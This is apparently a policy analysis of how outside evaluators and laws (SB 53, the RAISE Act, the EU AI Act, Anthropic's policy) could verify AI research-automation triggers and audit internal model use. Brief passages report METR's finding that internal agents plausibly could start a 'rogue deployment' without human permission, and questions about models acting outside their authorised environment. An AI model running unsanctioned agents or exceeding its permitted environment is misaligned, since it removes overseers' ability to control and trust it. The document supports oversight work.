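Developers worry most about losing trade secrets. An evaluator inside the company may overhear conversations or learn methods that nobody has written down. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on embedded assessments, propose supervision, separate workspaces and a waiting period before evaluators can work for a competitor. They argue that with strict enough rules, an evaluator could be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to join a rival immediately. These rules are a good way to limit the risk from individual evaluators, but they don't address the secrets that evaluators' publications could reveal.

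IFP thinks the concerns about publication are manageable. It argues that most leading companies in the US and China probably already know the general technical facts, and that the public interest in how a company automates its research outweighs commercial sensitivity. It makes an exception for some new breakthroughs. This exception could be large, because rivals would want to copy a method that doubles the pace of research. That is a reason to keep the method confidential, but not to withhold the estimate of its effect.

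Publication could also intensify competition. If Northgate reveals that it has moved half its chips from customers to internal agents, rivals may feel they have to do the same. Because of this risk, Charnock and Moreno's group would give such figures to regulators or to evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements. But announcing only that Northgate has met its trigger could have the same effect, and keeping that secret would defeat the trigger's purpose.

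Sharing documents with an auditor also carries legal risk for developers. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a company that shares frank internal documents with an auditor might have to produce them too. Agreements can require evaluators to warn the company about such demands and to seek confidential treatment, but they can't override a court. In the paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues note that a voluntary system exposes participating companies to extra risk while shielding those that don't take part.

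This is a strong argument for making disclosure compulsory, but IFP does not recommend legally requiring companies to publish data on research automation. It would limit mandates to information about risk management, such as safety frameworks and incident reports. A compromise would be to require companies to keep the data and show it to an auditor, but not to publish it.

Some developers may prefer not to measure their speedup if they have to publish the result. A confidential review reduces the incentive to avoid measuring. Charnock and Moreno's group acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to verify a company's report, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. This argument is least convincing when a company is close to a trigger, because an honest report could force it to slow down, and the estimates are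 so uncertain that it would be hard to prove a report was misleading.

### Capability test first, usage data second

It makes sense to start with a capability test, because it reveals much less about Northgate's business than its usage data does. Northgate could agree to let an outside evaluator test each stronger internal model. If the evaluator couldn't rule out that the model could double the pace of research, Northgate would have to hand over its usage data. The evaluator would make that judgment because Northgate would have an interest in the outcome.

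The logic is sound, since a model that could not double the pace of research cannot have done so. But the second stage would be slow if it started from scratch. If the capability test took two weeks and the records took 11, as at Anthropic, the answer would take three months. In that time, a company moving at twice its old pace would make as much progress as it used to make in six months.

Northgate could shorten the delay by depositing an encrypted copy of its records with the auditor every month. The auditor would get the key only after a capability finding. The deposits would also preserve the baseline and prevent Northgate from editing old logs once it knew that someone would read them. The second stage would have to continue once it began, because use can grow without any change to the model.

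The first stage might make no difference for the leading companies. METR's estimate for Anthropic is already close to a doubling, so an evaluator could hardly rule out that the company's best model can double the pace of research. The two-stage design would mainly let companies further behind skip the second stage. That would still be useful if a government wants one rule for the whole industry.

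The results of the two stages can agree or disagree:

| Could AI double the pace? | Has the pace doubled? | Possible explanations | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | AI helps too little to matter for the trigger | Test the next model |
| Yes | No | Staff use AI too little, something else holds research back, or one of the measurements is wrong | Apply the safeguards for the capability-based trigger and keep collecting usage data |
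| Yes | Yes | AI caused the speedup, or chips, staff or new ideas did | Apply both sets of safeguards while analysing the causes |
| No | Yes | Something other than AI caused the speedup, or the evaluator missed an ability or a model | Repeat the test with the staff's own tools and check the computing records |

When a capable model has not produced a speedup, usage data can show why. If Northgate's logs show little use, the speedup could arrive as soon as researchers change their habits, so the safeguards are urgent. If the logs show heavy use but researchers spend much of their time waiting for chips, the speedup could arrive when the next data centre opens. If use is heavy and researchers aren't waiting for chips, the capability test may have overstated what the model can do on real work.

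Even if potential and realized speedup match, AI may not have caused the realized speedup. Northgate could have a model good enough to double the pace of research, but double its pace that year because it tripled its computing power for experiments and hired a brilliant team. A framework that requires only a plausible link to AI, like Anthropic's, would probably count the trigger as met. One that requires AI to have caused the speedup, like OpenAI's lagging indicator, might not.

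The most dangerous case is a doubling that happens when the capability test results imply it can't. Under a strict two-stage rule, nobody would find out, because the usage data would be disclosed only if the test were passed.

The design therefore needs another way to open the records. A clear break in the trend of public scores could trigger an inspection, but it would show up late, or not at all if Northgate stopped releasing its best models. Random checks would cover that case. If each month's records had a one-in-six chance of inspection, regardless of the capability test's result, a year-long speedup would have only an 11% chance of going uninspected in all 12 months.

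## What do laws and company commitments already require?

No law in force in December 2026 provides for random inspections like these. The closest rules are California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act, and the European Union's AI Act together with its Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose models can sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act. GovAI points out that all three build on safety frameworks that companies had already written. The rules mostly require a company to write a framework and follow it, and they let the company choose its own triggers.

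| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties in force since August 2025; signing the Code is voluntary |
| Covers internal deployment? | Yes | Yes, for models with a link to New York | Disputed |
| Names research automation? | No | No | Yes |
| Reports on internal use | Risk summaries to a state office every three months, or on the company's own schedule | Risk summaries to a state office every three months, or on an agreed schedule | The company's framework; a detailed report if the model counts as on the market |
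| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Yes, even for unreleased models |
| Outside evaluation required? | No | No | Yes, with exceptions |
| Productivity data required? | No | No | No |

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. These developers must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they manage risks from using their models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of "catastrophic risk" from internal use.

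Catastrophic risk is defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A faster pace of research is not an incident, so if Northgate's pace doubled, its summary would have to mention this only if the company's own assessment linked the speedup to one of those harms.

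California could still enforce a research-automation trigger indirectly. Under SB 53, a large developer must comply with its own framework, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If Northgate's framework promised stronger security once the pace of research had doubled, ignoring that promise would break the law. But a company can keep its trigger in a different document, and a court might then find that California can't enforce it. Anthropic, for example, notes in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense of the words and deals with SB 53's definition in "separate compliance frameworks".

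SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The prohibition would cover an invented test result, but probably not an announcement by Northgate that its pace had not doubled when its central estimate was 1.95.

The law does little to preserve the records an auditor would need. A company that redacts a published document must keep the redacted text for five years, but the law doesn't require it to keep time records or usage logs. The law's whistleblower protections apply to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who compiles Northgate's productivity figures may not be covered, though California's general whistleblower law would still apply.

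Earlier versions of the bill were stronger. One draft required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but the final law does not. Later amendments, listed in another Assembly analysis, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed internal-use risk assessments from public disclosure. Summaries of those assessments are now confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them discuss research automation.

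SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027, any changes needed to the definitions of who and what the law covers. The aim is "external verifiability", meaning that people other than the developer can verify the definitions. The law doesn't set this aim for the triggers in a company's framework.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), defines catastrophic risk as California does, so it has the same gap. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version also dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protections.

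New York's law is stricter in other ways. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and renew it every two years. The state learns from this which companies to watch, but not which models they have. Penalties can reach $3 million for repeat violations. The office can also add reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. This power is the most useful part for research-automation triggers, because the office could try to use it to make companies report how much AI has sped up their research, without a new law.

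### How large are the gaps?

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies three weaknesses in these laws: their scope is unclear, assessments are too infrequent for models that keep changing, and regulators can't find out for themselves what companies are running.

They rightly note that neither state defines "extensive" internal use, which they treat as the threshold for regulation. But the word matters less than they suggest, because it appears only in a clause about how a company reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. The duty to send summaries applies to any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, however limited that use is. A bigger problem is that a company has to summarise only the assessments it makes, and its own framework largely determines when it makes one.

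New York's law also applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". It might not cover a model that Northgate trained in California and gave only to its staff there.

The objection about timing is stronger, and the problem is worse in California than Kwon and Casper describe. They call the summaries quarterly, but under SB 53 a company can choose another "reasonable schedule" and only has to inform the state. In New York, the office has to agree to a different schedule. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, and even with quarterly summaries, that whole period could fall between two of them.

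The third objection applies to both states. Their offices receive summaries, not the underlying data, and neither law gives them a right to inspect a company's records. The state would therefore have to rely on Northgate's own account of its success rates, its staff survey and whether it has a stronger model. New York's registration duty would not help the state check any of these.

### Europe names the risk

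The EU's Code is the only one of the three to name research automation. Its safety chapter, quoted in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), lists "capabilities to automate AI research and development" among the sources of systemic risk. This wording suits a capability-based trigger. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

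Pistillo considers it an open question whether the AI Act covers a model that never leaves the company. The Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service, including for its own use, but for general-purpose models the main scope clause mentions only placing them on the market. According to one of the Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, if a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Giving a model tools and access to a codebase would probably count as building it into a system, so Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act covers most internal models in operational use.

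An exemption for scientific research complicates this. It covers models and systems made and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Northgate could argue that a model it uses only to run AI experiments qualifies. Kwon and Casper argue that the exemption is for work such as safety studies on specially built models, and that speeding up commercial development is not scientific research within the exemption's meaning. Their argument seems stronger, and "sole purpose" would also exclude a model the company used for other work, such as accounting. But research automation is the internal use for which a company could most plausibly claim the exemption.

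Whether internal use counts as placing a model on the market affects how much regulators learn. Kwon and Casper write that for internal models, regulators mainly see the company's framework, a high-level description of its processes. The detailed Model Report, which includes test results, is due only when a company places a model on the market. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of the recital, because if internal use counts, the detailed report should be due for internal models too.

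Even then, the company has a lot of discretion. It sets its own risk tiers, and it updates its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that changes have "materially undermined" its earlier safety argument. More tools or more computing power per task can count as such changes. But if Northgate's staff use an unchanged model ten times as much, the company could argue that the model's capabilities are the same and no update is due. The Code could therefore miss increased use, which is the most likely way for a company to reach a usage-based trigger unexpectedly. Regulators can request further documents, but they have to know which ones to request.

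### What Congress might change

According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, there was still no comprehensive federal AI law by late October 2026. The White House wants to stop states from writing their own AI laws, and Colorado's is being contested in court. A federal act could override a state statute, but an executive order cannot repeal one by itself. Under one of its own clauses, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

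Two congressional drafts would do this. One is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page bipartisan House draft from June. It would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year in return for a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. For checking triggers, this could be a good trade if auditors had to examine research automation and could see internal records, but it would be a poor one if they checked only released models.

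The other is a Senate draft. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

A third bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, dates from September 2025. Kwon and Casper explain that it would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights for evaluation. That access would be excellent for testing capabilities, but it would not show how researchers spend their time or what caused a speedup. The bill's main sanction is a ban on deployment, which it defines as giving people outside the company access to a model. If Northgate kept its model in-house, it could refuse to cooperate without being affected by the ban.

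### Anthropic's rules for internal models

Anthropic goes further than the state laws by committing to publish information about some of its internal models. Under version 3.4 of its policy, it issues a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all its public models, plus any internal model it judges to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model in use for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

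Once Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of these kinds than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, even if its next report is due later. The 30 days run from that determination, not from first use. If this rule had applied to Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had made its determination on 24 February 2026, the first day of internal use, the analysis would have been due on 26 March, 12 days before the public announcement. If the company had taken two weeks to decide, the deadline would have fallen after the announcement.

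Outsiders can learn through these rules about models they would otherwise not know existed. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the August risk report described a model that Anthropic did not intend to release. But whether Anthropic has to report a model depends mainly on its own view of the risk. Its staff could use a model heavily for research without Anthropic having to report it, as long as Anthropic did not judge the model significantly riskier and people still directed the work.

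Anthropic also plans to keep logs of all critical AI development activities and have AI systems search those logs for security problems and suspicious behaviour, a state it calls "eyes on everything". The logs could also give an auditor much of the usage data for the doubling clause, but version 3.4 does not commit Anthropic to sharing them with one.

### When is an outside review mandatory?

Anthropic must commission a full external review if a risk report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its automated-research threshold and the public version of the report is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if readers can't meaningfully judge the company's conclusions because important information is missing.

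The first condition is circular. It requires an outside review only after the company concludes that it has crossed the threshold, but the review is most useful when people doubt the company's claim that it has not. In the August risk report, for example, Anthropic concluded that it had not reached a doubling, so its policy did not require the review in which METR found a crossing plausible.

The redaction condition depends less on one person's judgement. The chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted. At least 200 employees also see the full version and can object if the public version leaves out too much.

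The Trust, a body outside the company's management that helps choose its board, can also bypass the first condition. Since 29 April 2026, Anthropic has had to arrange a review whenever the Trust requests one, whether or not the company thinks it has crossed the threshold. The Trust must also approve the reviewers. This is an improvement, but the review can be private and cover only part of a report, and the Trust relies on Anthropic's briefings to know when to request one. The Trust had not requested a review of the August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thought the Trust should at least request a review next time.

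The next report is due by mid-February 2027, since the last one came out in mid-August. It could also show how the mandatory review rule works after Anthropic's November announcement that it had met the trigger. The policy requires a review when a *model* crosses the threshold, but Anthropic based its announcement on expectations, not on any current model. Read literally, the policy does not yet require a review, even though the company has met its trigger.

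In a mandatory review, Anthropic could withhold from the reviewer only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. It would ask for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer would assess the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, and could criticise Anthropic's conduct during the review, but could not publish confidential details such as a model's "architecture, cost, or size". Cost is central to the replacement clause, so the public might see the reviewer's verdict on that clause without the cost figure behind it.

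### The reviews so far

METR has published reviews of four Anthropic risk reports, and version 3.4 would not have required any of these reviews. In the first, a pilot from October 2025, METR (2025) considered Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. It then published reviews of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report in March 2026, the February report's section on automated research in May, and the corresponding section of the August report in November.

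In both spring reviews, METR assessed the text it had originally received and, separately, a revised version. METR recommends the original review of the automated-research section, which shows readers what Anthropic had been prepared to publish before anyone outside criticised it. METR also urged Anthropic to report more leading indicators of AI progress. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages missing from the public sabotage report and answers to more than two dozen questions from the earlier review, so an outsider with only the published reports could not have done the same work.

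METR's exercise at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the spring was broader and was also voluntary. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. That finding does not show whether a research-automation trigger has been met.

People without such an agreement can ask for records but may not get them. In August 2026, US Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic for logs from its cybersecurity incidents and asked how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised environment in the past year. In a second letter, he complained that Anthropic had released no logs and had not answered that question (Casar, 2026).

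### What the developers want the law to require

Anthropic has proposed a law that would remove the circularity in its own policy. Its June 2026 Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) would require large developers to test for and report on four risks: automated research, biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly engage an independent evaluator, regardless of what they had concluded about their own thresholds.

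The evaluator would see the full risk report, have access to the company's most capable models and publish a review. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Anthropic also thinks Congress should not override state laws unless it passes a federal regime at least as strong as this one.

These proposals would meet most of the needs of a capability-based check but would do less for a usage-based one. Evaluators could ask relevant questions and receive "reasonable responses", but they would have no explicit right to usage logs, staffing figures or computing records. Companies would not have to keep a baseline either.

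OpenAI has argued that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improvement, which comes closer to a usage-based duty. Its research-acceleration reports are a voluntary version of this, but the definition of success in them changed between September and November. A legal duty would need fixed definitions, because both versions could comply with a law that let each company choose its own measures.
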